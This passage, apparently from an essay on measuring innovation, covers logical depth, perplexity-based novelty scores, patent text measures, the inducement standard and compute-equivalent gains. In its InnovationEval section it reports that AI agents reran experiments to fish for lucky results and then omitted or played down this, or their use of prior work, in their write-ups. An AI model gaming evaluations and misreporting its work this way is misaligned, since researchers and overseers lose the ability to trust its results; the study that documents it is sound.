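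Bennett's alternative, logical depth, measures computing time instead of description length. An object is deep if its shortest program, and any program nearly as short, takes a long time to produce it. A string of zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the string and copies it out. The second million digits of pi look random, but a short program can calculate them in many steps. They are probably deep, though nobody has proved it.

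Bennett's later essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) gives the definition in terms of explanations. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. Any explanation in which the object arose quickly therefore includes at least s bits of arbitrary assumptions. Bennett also proved a "slow growth law", under which a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that involves chance can do so only with low probability.

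The essay also defines one object as deep relative to another if every nearly shortest program that produces the first from the second runs slowly. If the second object is the prior art, a deep invention is one that is easy to state but takes a great deal of work to find. Relative depth is the closest that information theory comes to measuring effort, and random noise does not score highly on it.

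Logical depth measures the fastest route from the short description to the result, not the work people actually did, so the work spent on failed drug trials would not count if a faster route existed. It might also credit an inventor with work done by nature. Penicillin is probably deep because it is a product of the mould's long evolution, but Fleming only had to notice it. Depth is also hard to establish. Proving that an object is deep takes exponential effort, according to Bennett, and nobody can prove in general that an object is shallow. Logical depth therefore clarifies what description length leaves out, but it is not a practical way to measure a patent.

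### Language models as the code

Two standard computers can give different values for an object's Kolmogorov complexity, but the difference never exceeds a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one simulate the other. That difference hardly matters for a file of a million bits, but it can be larger than an inventive step of 23 bits. A measure of innovation therefore needs a code that matches what skilled people in the field know and expect.

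Large language models are a plausible candidate for measuring an innovation in bits. Such a model goes through a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprisal of a token is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, and the surprisals add up to the text's description length in bits under that model. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token, so a perplexity of 8 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

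Wang (2024), in *A Content-Based Novelty Measure for Scholarly Publications*, tried to measure novelty in bits with a small GPT-2-type model trained from scratch on English Wikipedia. One test used a passage on quantum physics that broke off after proposing to use photonic crystals "at". The model gave the next word "low", as in "low temperature", a probability of 0.17, or 2.58 bits, and "room" a probability of 0.05, or 4.42 bits. Physicists usually need low temperatures to observe quantum entanglement, so "room" should be the more surprising word, as the model found. But the gap is only 1.8 bits, which seems small for such a difficult experiment, and the model's probability is for the next word rather than the experiment's success.

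Wang then had three experts rate 80 short papers from a yearly contest on identifying authors by their writing. All three judged 25 of the papers novel, and these had a significantly higher average surprisal than the rest. Eight papers scored above 5 bits per token although the experts did not agree that they were novel. Two of them were full of mathematical formulas, and another used odd syntax and informal language.

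Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, worked on a much larger scale, using five open models, including Llama-3-8B and the older GPT-2, to score the abstracts of more than two million papers. Each model scored only papers that appeared after its training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. The models gave different scores but ranked the papers in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.93.

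To check that perplexity tracks surprise, Zhang and Evans asked 11 scientists from different fields to name papers they had found surprising or unsurprising. They also collected papers from lists of the year's breakthroughs. The table gives the average scores under Llama-3-8B.

| Group of papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| 33 papers the scientists called surprising | 13.20 |
| Papers linked to *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 | 12.25 |
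| Highlights of the year from *Chemical & Engineering News* | 12.19 |
| 327 retracted research articles | 12.09 |
| *Physics World*'s breakthroughs of the year | 11.02 |
| 20 papers the scientists called unsurprising | 9.63 |
| 1.6 million research articles | 9.15 |
| 145,000 review articles | 8.97 |

The order is mostly what one would expect, since reviews summarise what a field already knows. But retracted articles scored almost as high as papers by the people on *Nature*'s list, so perplexity can't distinguish a breakthrough from a paper that should not have been published. The papers the panel called unsurprising also ranked above 64% of all papers. The panel chose freely, so its two groups of papers may differ in field and style as well as in surprise. The choice of model can also change the order. DeepSeek-LLM-7B gave reviews a higher average perplexity than research articles, while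 the other models gave them a lower one.

### A two-sided reception

In the natural and social sciences, papers with high perplexity were more common at both ends of the journal rankings. For each unit of log perplexity, the odds of appearing in the top 5% of journals by impact factor rose by a factor of at least 1.72, and the odds of appearing in the bottom 5% by at least 1.65. The pattern held after Zhang and Evans allowed for field, month of publication and length of abstract. Editors also accepted such papers unusually slowly or unusually quickly.

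Conference reviewers were less confident about high-perplexity papers and used words like "perhaps" and "might" more often when reviewing them. They rated these papers slightly higher on average, but the correlation was as low as 0.03, so perplexity explained about a thousandth of the variation in ratings. At seven AI conferences in 2024, the 127 papers that won awards had higher perplexity than the 10,639 that did not.

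High-perplexity papers also received fewer early citations, even within the top journals. This resembles the delayed recognition that Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found for new combinations of journals. But nearly all of the high-perplexity papers came out after March 2023, too recently for anyone to know which ones will change their fields. The claim of "transformative impact" in the paper's title therefore rests on journal prestige, early citations from other fields and similar signs.

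In the arts and humanities the pattern reversed. Among about 75,000 papers, each additional unit of log perplexity went with less than a third of the odds of appearing in a top journal and at least 3.5 times the odds of appearing in a bottom one. Papers with higher perplexity also received fewer citations. Zhang and Evans conclude that the sciences reward surprise and humanistic scholarship does not. But perplexity may measure something different in the humanities. A philosophy abstract, unlike a chemistry abstract, might score high because of unusual names, literary phrasing or awkward translation. A similar problem could affect the results for bottom journals in the sciences, since clumsy English can both raise a paper's perplexity and keep it out of better journals.

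### Wording or ideas?

Zhang and Evans tested how much the wording matters by replacing one to ten randomly chosen nouns, verbs or adjectives with synonyms in each of 1,000 abstracts. The perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation, so they conclude that the score reflects scientific meaning and not just phrasing.

That limit still allows a large shift. If scores follow a bell curve, the average ranks of the papers that the panel called surprising and unsurprising were about 0.7 to 1.2 standard deviations apart, depending on the model. A shift of half a standard deviation would cover roughly 40% to 70% of that gap. The test also replaces only a few words, leaving the sentence structure, the jargon and the author's command of English unchanged. A stronger test would have several people write up the same result independently and compare the scores.

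The study's own example, an abstract about how liquids turn into glass, shows the problem. The abstract proposes a "distortions-sensitive" analysis, and Llama-3-8B gave the token "distort" a probability of about 1 in 500,000, or 19 bits. Some of those bits may come from the unusual method, but any specific technical term would have been improbable at that point, and most English speakers would write "distortion-sensitive".

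Wang's paraphrase test comes closer to separating ideas from wording. ChatGPT rewrote the sentences about room temperature and low temperature twenty times each, and the room-temperature versions still had a higher average surprisal. This is good evidence that some of the score persists when the wording changes, but it comes from a single pair of sentences.

Most of the bits in an abstract probably have little to do with its idea. An average research article has a perplexity of 9.15, or about 3.2 bits per token, so a 250-token abstract carries about 800 bits even when the work is routine. At 13.20, the average for the surprising papers, it would carry about 930. The idea may account for some of the extra 130 bits, but the wording may also contribute.

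Perplexity is also limited as a measure of lumpiness because the scores of successive papers, being averages per token, do not add up to a total. Zhang and Evans also warn that it can miss advances in methods, computation or data that authors describe in ordinary language. For example, an AI paper reporting a fifty-fold saving in computing power and one reporting a 2% saving could have abstracts that differ only in that number.

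### Breakthroughs in patent texts

A text measure can include later documents as well as the one describing the idea. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the wording of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. They call a patent important if its wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

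They first weight each term by the logarithm of how rare it was in earlier patents. This is a kind of surprisal, since in base 2 a term found in one of every 1,024 earlier patents would get a weight of about 10. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", so the phrase gets a high weight there even though thousands of later patents used it. Two patents are similar if they share many heavily weighted terms. A patent's importance is its total similarity to patents of the following years, divided by its total similarity to patents of the previous five years. Random text would score low because no later patent would resemble it.

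Elias Howe's 1846 sewing-machine patent, for example, had no close match among earlier patents, but sixteen closely similar ones followed within five years, all for improvements to the sewing machine.

Kelly and colleagues checked the measure on about 250 historically significant patents. On average, these ranked above 74% of all patents by the measure and above 54% by citations. Most of that gap comes from the age of the patents, because the Patent Office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. After adjusting for year of issue, the figures were 78% for the measure and 75% for citations. The measure put pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth, so a very important invention can rank low.

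Kelly and colleagues call the top 10% of patents breakthroughs, after adjusting for changes over time that affect all patents alike. The number of breakthroughs per person rose in three waves, around 1870–1880, 1920–1935 and from 1985 onwards. Because this count uses a fixed cutoff, it doesn't measure how much bigger the largest were than the rest.

The way a computer represents text can reverse a result. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar patents of the same period were, using the claims of 11 million patents from 1836 to 2023. With weighted word counts, average similarity rose by about 1.5 standard deviations after 1900. With a modern language model that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, average similarity fell by about 1.5 standard deviations.

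Ganguli and colleagues tested the methods against human ratings, official patent classes and interferences, which are cases where patent examiners found that two inventors had independently claimed the same invention. The language model did much better than word counts. The fall in similarity also fits the decline in interferences, which accounted for up to one in twenty patents in the nineteenth century and have since become more than 98% rarer.

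This does not overturn the rankings of Kelly and colleagues, who used a different weighting and adjusted for year. But their adjustment assumes that changes in language affect all patents of a given year equally, and the three waves depend on that assumption. Interferences can be used to test any such code, because a good code should need very few extra bits to describe the second of two identical inventions.

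## Can obviousness be measured instead of judged?

Bit counts depend on an idea's wording, and patent verdicts depend on who judges it. Two other approaches try to measure how hard the idea was to reach. Some legal scholars ask how much the search would have cost and how much longer the public would have waited for the invention without a patent system. Some AI researchers give a machine the knowledge that existed before a discovery and test how much of the discovery it can reproduce.

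### Years of delay

In *Graham*, the Supreme Court said the obviousness requirement was meant to weed out inventions that people would have devised and disclosed without the inducement of a patent. Courts have rarely used this reasoning to decide cases. In *The Inducement Standard of Patentability*, Abramowicz and Duffy (2011) argue that courts should, and call this test the inducement standard.

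Taken literally, the standard would allow almost no patents, because almost every invention would arrive eventually. Abramowicz and Duffy therefore ask whether the prospect of a patent brings an invention forward by a substantial period. If the invention arrives at least twenty years sooner, the public loses nothing, because the patent expires by the time the invention would have appeared anyway. If it arrives only a day sooner, the public pays monopoly prices for twenty years for one extra day of use. The patent breaks even when the benefit of having the invention sooner equals the cost of the patent for the rest of its term.

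To estimate the delay, they assume that firms compete to invent, so somebody will do it as soon as the profits an inventor can keep cover the cost. A patent lets the inventor keep twenty years of profits. Without one, the inventor keeps perhaps two years of profits before rivals copy the product. The delay in years then works out as

ln(reward with a patent ÷ reward without one) ÷ (g + c),

where ln is the natural logarithm, g is the rate at which yearly profits grow and c is the rate at which the cost of inventing falls. With profits growing at 4% a year and an interest rate of 6%, the patent is worth a little over eight times as much as the two-year head start. Abramowicz and Duffy get these results:

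| Yearly fall in the cost of inventing | How much sooner the invention comes with a patent |
|---|---|
| None | 50 years |
| 6% | Just over 20 years |
| 20% | About 8 years |
| 95% | A few months |

A longer head start shortens the delay. If inventors could keep five years of profits without a patent, the delay in the second row would fall from twenty years to about twelve.

The formula includes how fast the cost of the invention falls, but not the cost itself. A cheap wrench and an expensive drug can therefore have the same delay. By this measure, an invention is small if progress in the field was about to make it affordable anyway, however much skill it took, so nearly every step looks small in a field where research costs fall quickly. Abramowicz and Duffy expect many software inventions to fail their test because programmers need computers for their experiments and computing keeps getting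 cheaper.

Their delay is the time lost if nobody could get a patent, but a forecaster who worries about one team's discovery needs to know how much later the idea would have come without that team. An idea could need the prospect of a patent and still have five teams close behind the first, so that losing the first team would delay it only a little.

The length of the delay also depends on what counts as the innovation's arrival. In 1998, an inventor applied for a patent on small preview images of documents, when most computers may have been too slow to make them practical. Abramowicz and Duffy would count from the arrival of a usable product, so a patent application that only predicts what faster computers will make possible would get little credit. To judge software for a laundry-folding robot, they would assume the robot already exists and ask who would then write the software without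 a patent.

### Expected cost

The inducement standard can also use money as its unit. If each attempt at an invention costs $1 million and has a 1 in 20 chance of success, the expected cost of the invention is $20 million. If the rewards available without a patent are $5 million, no sensible researcher would start. The expected cost is four times the reward, and that ratio could serve as a measure of the step.

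Expected cost is the price of one attempt multiplied by the average number of attempts. Its logarithm is therefore the log of the price plus the surprisal of success, which is 4.3 bits in this case. Unlike a pure bit count, expected cost includes the cost of testing. Expected costs also add up across a series of steps, as a measure of lumpiness requires.

Abramowicz and Duffy would apply this by giving the skilled person ordinary economic sense as well as ordinary technical skill. In their example, an AIDS vaccine is obvious, however unfamiliar it looks, if a scientific discovery made the experiments that led to it clearly worth trying even without a patent, but not if researchers would sensibly have spent their limited funds on something else. This also gives a clearer meaning to the Supreme Court's phrase "obvious to try", which otherwise leaves open how much trying is reasonable.

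The standard is hard to apply because it depends on the odds of success that people would have given beforehand, and they seldom write these down. In 2003 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that many scholars thought the standard right in theory but impossible to administer. Abramowicz and Duffy reply that it only has to work slightly better than the present test. They don't expect judges to build economic models in ordinary cases, just as juries in negligence cases don't calculate the cost of precautions.

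The one reported appeals decision that applied the inducement test shows how it can go wrong. Peter Roberts spent about six months in 1963 designing a socket wrench with a button that released the socket, so that a mechanic with greasy hands could change it easily. In *Roberts v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.*, Judge Richard Posner reasoned that the parts were well known, the market was there, and somebody would soon have made the wrench without a patent. Posner relied on an earlier wrench patent by Carpenter but did not mention that it dated from 1928. About 35 years had passed without anyone taking the supposedly easy step. The full court later overturned the decision and rejected the test. Abramowicz and Duffy think the court should have rejected only Posner's way of applying it.

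Their alternative is to look for a recent change that made the invention much cheaper or more useful, such as a new component or a sudden rise in demand. An invention that appears soon after such a change has probably only just become obvious, while one that appears after decades without such a change is probably not obvious. The history of the wrench supports Roberts, although the 35-year gap could also mean that few people wanted a better way to handle greasy sockets.

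### When several people invent the same thing

Independent invention is direct evidence of how much later an invention would have come without its inventor. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in February 1876. If Bell had never lived, the telephone would probably have come at about the same time. Such coincidences are common. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently.

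The gap between the first inventor and the second is an estimate of how long everyone would have waited without the first. Suppose that independent teams reach an idea at random, one every four years on average. There is then a 22% chance that the second team will arrive within a year of the first. If teams arrive only once every twenty years on average, that chance is 5%. Two teams arriving within a year of each other is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the step was small. If such coincidences happen all the time in a field, that is much stronger evidence that one team's absence would hardly matter.

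The record of independent inventions of the same thing is incomplete, because other teams usually stop once the first has published. A company that makes the same discovery and keeps it secret also goes unrecorded. These gaps make inventions look more exceptional than they were.

Under the inducement standard, it also matters why others were working on the problem. If two firms race for the same patent, neither was indispensable, but neither might have tried without the prospect of a patent. Abramowicz and Duffy give most weight to rivals who developed and sold the same technology with no plan to patent it. The pedal case is close to this, since KSR added its sensor to meet an order from General Motors before the Patent Office had granted Engelgau's patent.

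### A machine in place of the skilled person

Unlike a historical coincidence, a machine's attempt at a problem can be repeated a thousand times. Ryan Abbott, a law professor and physician, proposed in his 2019 article *Everything Is Obvious* that patent law should eventually make use of this. The law assumes that the skilled person has the ordinary tools of the field. Abbott therefore argues that once researchers routinely use AI systems that can invent, the skilled person should be someone using such a system, and later perhaps the system itself. A patent office could then test obviousness by checking whether a standard machine can reproduce the invention easily enough.

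The proposal answers one of Mandel's worries about hindsight, since a machine that has never seen the invention cannot find it obvious in retrospect. It would also give every applicant the same judge. Abbott accepted that the bar for a patent would rise as machines improved, until almost everything became obvious and patents as we know them ended.

Abramowicz and Duffy's analysis suggests an objection. They argue that if the hope of patents leads an industry to hire better researchers, the law should not raise the standard of ordinary skill, because that would punish the investment. The same argument would apply to an industry that buys expensive AI systems in the hope of patents. Under the inducement standard, the test would include the machine only if people would have run it on the problem without the hope of a patent. The test would then depend on the cost of running the machine as well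 as its ability.

Patent authorities have asked about the idea but have not adopted it. In 2020 the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, asked in an issues paper whether an algorithm trained on data from the relevant field should replace the skilled person for inventions generated by AI. In April 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked the public how the spread of AI should affect the skilled person's level of skill, and whether text that a machine produced without human involvement should count as prior art.

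### Rediscovering a hidden method

In October 2026 Epoch AI published the first results of InnovationEval, a test that comes close to Abbott's proposal, although its purpose was to find out whether AI can automate AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the researchers gave AI agents the same starting point as a recent paper that the models had not seen, then compared the agents' findings with the paper's.

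The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way of improving a language model after its main training, in which the model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had to develop a new technique of this kind and beat a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), about sixteen days on eight chips, which cost thousands of dollars. Neither had internet access. The agents had to do the whole job, from thinking of ideas to running and analysing experiments and deciding when to stop.

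On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and when the researchers compared scores at similar training times, the legitimate part of the gain fell to 15%. Even that seemed to come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The agents' own accounts were more flattering. When they made little progress, both reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes make a useless method look better. Transcripts show both recognised this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measurements, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the agents'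 mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Anyone measuring an inventive step this way would have to rerun the agents' experiments rather than rely on their reports.

Before the researchers had finished, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its account did not mention SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several bad experiments. It then presented a different change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score. Neither model matched the original paper, and Fable 5 fell short even when given the paper's text.

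These last results make it hard to read the 15% as a measure of how big a step SDPO was. A model that falls short when given the method would also fall short without it, even if the idea were easy to think of. Isolating the effect of the idea requires comparing the two conditions. For example, if an agent recovered 60% of a gain with the full description and 15% without it, the missing idea would account for a factor of four, and poor implementation would account for the 40% the agent missed even with the description. InnovationEval also tested only one innovation, so it cannot be used to rank SDPO against others.

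The set-up also involves some hindsight. By asking for a new technique at one particular stage of training, the researchers told the agents that there was something to find there, an assurance the SDPO team did not have. European patent examiners face the same difficulty when they word the problem. A narrower request would have made the step smaller still.

### How much of a hint does an agent need?

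The amount of help a machine needs before it succeeds could give a finer scale of obviousness. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with graded hints, based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error in the least time. Each new record comes with its code and an explanation, so each advance is a documented innovation.

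The benchmark turns 19 of these transitions into tasks. An agent receives the previous record's training code and tries to make it faster, either with no hint or with one or more of these:

- pseudocode, an outline of the new steps in a form between English and a programming language
- a description of the change in plain words
- a short imitation research paper about it

DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the hints, and the researchers corrected them. They then measured the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovered:

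(old record's time − agent's time) ÷ (old record's time − new record's time).

If the old record is 10 minutes, the new one is 8 and the agent reaches 9, the agent has recovered 50% of the improvement. An agent that copies the old code unchanged scores zero, and one that makes it slower scores below zero.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models from early 2025 with five search methods, in 6,840 runs of about ten hours each. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. The table shows the average share each model recovered with hints, using the search method that did best overall.

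| Model | Pseudocode | Plain description | Short paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 43% | 17% | 25% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 7% | 20% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 16% | 16% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18% | 14% | 19% | 20% |

The size of a hint can be measured in bits. A hint that points to one of 1,024 possible directions carries 10 bits. If an agent always succeeds with that hint, then an agent that picks a direction at random has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding. The shortest hint that works therefore puts an upper limit on the size of the step in bits, for that agent and that amount of computing. An innovation that an agent finds with no hint is tiny, one that needs a hint pointing to part of the code is larger, and one that needs every line of pseudocode is larger again.

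This only works if more information never makes an agent do worse, and in the benchmark it often did. The pseudocode helped o3-mini much more than the longer descriptions, and in four of the five search methods it did worse with all three hints than with the pseudocode alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3-mini used long inputs less well, whereas R1 benefited from them. With a single hint, R1 often did worse than if it had left the code alone, probably because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. So an innovation that needed the short paper can't be ranked above one that needed the pseudocode. A usable scale would need hints that each contain the one before, and agents able to ignore what they don't need.

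One record shows how an agent's lack of skill can look like a large inventive step. It depended on FlexAttention, a software tool released in August 2024, which R1 and o3-mini may not have known from their training. When the researchers added documentation for the tool to the instructions, the share of the speedup that the agents recovered fell from 10% to 6% for o3-mini and from 9% to 7% for R1. Agents also did worse on later records even when they were given hints that specified the change, so at least part of the difficulty of those records came from the increasingly complicated code.

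Results got worse when agents had to build on their own work. Zhao and colleagues gave o3-mini all the hints and had it start each task from the code it had produced in the previous task. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third. A human researcher who reproduces a published method can usually start from a working version of the method before it.

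The fraction recovered also doesn't measure the size of the original improvement, because the formula divides by it. Recovering half of a two-second speedup scores the same as recovering half of a ten-minute one, so the fraction would complement a measure of gains but could not replace it. The later section on the speedrun adds a measure of effort for such records: the human hours behind each improvement.

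### Contamination and a moving yardstick

If a model has read about an innovation during training, reproducing it shows memory and makes the step look too small. Within months, InnovationEval could no longer use its two newest models as clean tests. The speedrun records were public before developers finished collecting training data for at least some of the models in the benchmark, which makes their failures more striking but any future success hard to interpret. A tester can use a model whose training data ends earlier, but older models are usually worse at programming. Each innovation therefore has only a short period in which a capable model can be used to measure it fairly. That period has already passed for the inventions of 1900, unless somebody trains a strong model only on older text.

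A model can also be contaminated without training on the original paper. Later articles, code and discussions often treat a good idea as common knowledge, and a model trained on them could propose the idea without any sign that it came from the training data. The safest design checks that the model cannot describe the method when asked, but even this would miss a model that learned the idea under another name.

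The measure also changes with each generation of models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 on the same task, making a program for adapting a language model run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours. The same improvement would therefore count as eight hours of effort with Opus 4.6 but only about 4.4 with Fable 5.

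Patent law accepts this kind of movement because it judges each invention by what was known at its date. Comparing the steps within a field instead requires one fixed model for all of them. But a fixed model tends to be useless if it is too weak or too strong. A weak model fails at every step and so cannot distinguish a medium step from a large one, while a strong model's training data probably includes most of the steps. Two models that overlap on some innovations could link the scales, as examiners link the results of different school tests, but nobody has shown that models would rank innovations in the same order.

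Agents can also fail when they have good ideas. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) studied systems that improve AI agents by writing new instructions or skills for them and keeping the versions that score higher. Across seven such methods, six models and more than 10 million model calls, the systems proposed helpful changes, but test scores were so noisy that selection was no better than chance at telling helpful changes from harmful ones. A rediscovery test would record this as a failure to find the idea, even though the agent had found it and discarded it. InnovationEval's reruns show the opposite mistake, in which noise makes a useless idea look good.

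Ren's result suggests a simple change to rediscovery tests. Testers could examine every idea the agent tried, as well as its final submission, and count how often the target appears. That would measure how readily the agent produces the idea, separately from whether it can recognise or implement it. Testers would still have the difficulty of judging whether an agent's idea is the same as the human one. Zhao and colleagues compared the agents' code with the human code and found only a modest tendency for more similar code to bring more of the speedup, since an agent can achieve much of a gain with a different method.

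*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that benchmarks for AI research cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, while much real research is more open-ended. This also limits rediscovery tests, which suit training speed and test scores because a computer can check the answer. When an innovation consists of asking a new question, such as whether a mould could cure infections, the agent has no score to raise, and supplying the question would give away most of the idea.

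## How is a machine-learning innovation measured in compute?

Rediscovery tests estimate how hard an idea was to find, but AI researchers more often measure how much compute it saves. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) it takes to train a model. The calculation relies on a regularity called a scaling law.

### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model by having it predict text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. They track its loss, which is its average surprisal per token on text it has not seen. When they make the model bigger and give it more text, the loss falls along a smooth curve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a formula for this curve that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

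L = E + A ÷ N<sup>α</sup> + B ÷ D<sup>β</sup>

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can use a bigger model only by training on less text. If the developer balances the two well, the reducible loss, which is the sum of the second and third terms, falls roughly as a power of compute. With an exponent of −0.1, for example, doubling the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 7%, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 21%.

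### The compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an innovation, also called a compute multiplier, is

CEG = C<sub>b</sub> ÷ C<sub>e</sub>

where C<sub>b</sub> is the compute that the old method needs to reach some level of performance, and C<sub>e</sub> is the compute that the new method needs to reach the same level. If the old method needs 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and the new one needs 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, the gain is 4.

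Often researchers know only that a change lowered the error at a fixed amount of compute, and they use the scaling law to convert that into an equivalent increase in compute. Suppose the reducible error falls as compute to the power −0.1, and a change cuts it by 10%. Matching this with the old method would take x times as much compute, where x<sup>−0.1</sup> = 0.9, so x = 0.9<sup>−10</sup>, or about 2.9. The same percentage cut is equivalent to a larger increase in compute when the curve is flatter. In the data of Ho and colleagues, the loss fell roughly as compute to the power −0.05, so a 10% cut is equivalent to using about 8 times as much compute.

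Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that every leading AI company regularly finds such multipliers. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes the typical sizes he gave: many of about 1.2, some of about 2 and occasionally one of about 10. The table converts each size into a cut in the reducible error (again with an exponent of −0.1) and into the number of 1.2-fold steps that would have the same combined effect, since gains multiply.

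| Multiplier | Cut in reducible error | Equivalent number of 1.2-fold steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 21% | 12.6 |

If a company found thirteen small multipliers for every very large one, about half of its progress would therefore come from the large ones. Amodei did not say how many of each there are, and companies rarely publish them.

The compute-equivalent gain meets several of the conditions for a usable measure. It has a unit, the logarithms of successive gains add up, and researchers can calculate it as soon as they have trained both versions. But it measures only one kind of consequence, the compute a change saves. The one-line change that let networks grow past a hundred layers would score the same as any other change that saved as much compute, even one that took a large team years to find.

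### Rerunning old models

The modern use of the measure goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Its baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet included the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test pictures in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from open-source code, stopped each one when it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations used in training. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

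The table lists the networks that held the record and the gains Hernandez and Brown measured. The last two columns follow from those gains.

| Network | Year | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over previous record | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 39% |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 2.6 | 25% |
| ShuffleNet, version 1 | 2017 | 21 | 1.9 | 17% |
| ShuffleNet, version 2 | 2018 | 25 | 1.2 | 5% |
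| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44 | 1.8 | 15% |

Progress looks only moderately lumpy here, but each network combines several ideas. Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain to five of them, including sparser connections, a technique for training hundred-layer networks and a better choice of network size. They did not run experiments to separate the contributions, and they warn that such gains may combine unpredictably.

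Seemingly minor choices also changed the results. AlexNet's original training run passed over the pictures 90 times but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) smoothly instead of in sudden drops often raised a newer network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

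A more serious gap is that the method cannot score AlexNet, because no earlier system had reached its accuracy and so there was no C<sub>b</sub> to measure. Hernandez and Brown think that the first system to achieve something often represents a much larger gain than the refinements that follow. They guess that scaling up an older game-playing program to AlphaGo's level could have taken 1,000 times more compute, or even more. The refinement they measured in Go was much smaller: AlphaZero needed an eighth of the compute of AlphaGo Zero to play equally well. A record of gains measured this way could therefore leave out the largest steps, which matter most in an argument about lumpiness.

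Researchers can also test one change at a time by training the same model with and without it on the same data. Josephson's team did this with a small version of GPT-2 that had 165 million parameters. Three changes that help at any size (a way of keeping the numbers inside the network stable, a new encoding of word order and a faster implementation of a central step) together gave a gain of about 3.5. This is the cleanest way to measure a single innovation, but few researchers outside the leading companies can afford to repeat such experiments on large models.

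### Improvements added after training

Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by teaching them to use a search engine. These improvements show up on different tests in different units, so nobody can compare them directly. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the compute-equivalent gain as a common currency. Their procedure has four steps:

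1. Measure how well a model trained with compute C performs without the improvement.
2. Measure how well a model trained with the same compute performs with it.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match the result of step 2.
4. Divide C′ by C.

They ran no experiments, so for step 3 they searched published results for a small improved model that beat a larger unimproved one. In one case, Google researchers had prompted their PaLM models to reason step by step before answering. On some sets of math word problems, this helped the 62-billion-parameter model more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model did. All the PaLM models had trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and the gain was 540 ÷ 62, or about 9. Such a comparison usually gives only a minimum estimate of the gain.

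When no such pair existed, they estimated the gain from a trend. OpenAI had trained a second model to pick the best of many answers to mathematics problems, and then improved it by having people check every line of reasoning instead of only the final answer. This raised the success rate by 8 percentage points. Using about 200 times more training compute had raised it by 20 points. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, 8 points correspond to 200<sup>8/20</sup>, or about 8 times more compute.

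Most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues found were above 5, and many were above 20. The table shows the range.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better among thousands of candidate programs | About 6 | Less than 2 times higher |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times higher |
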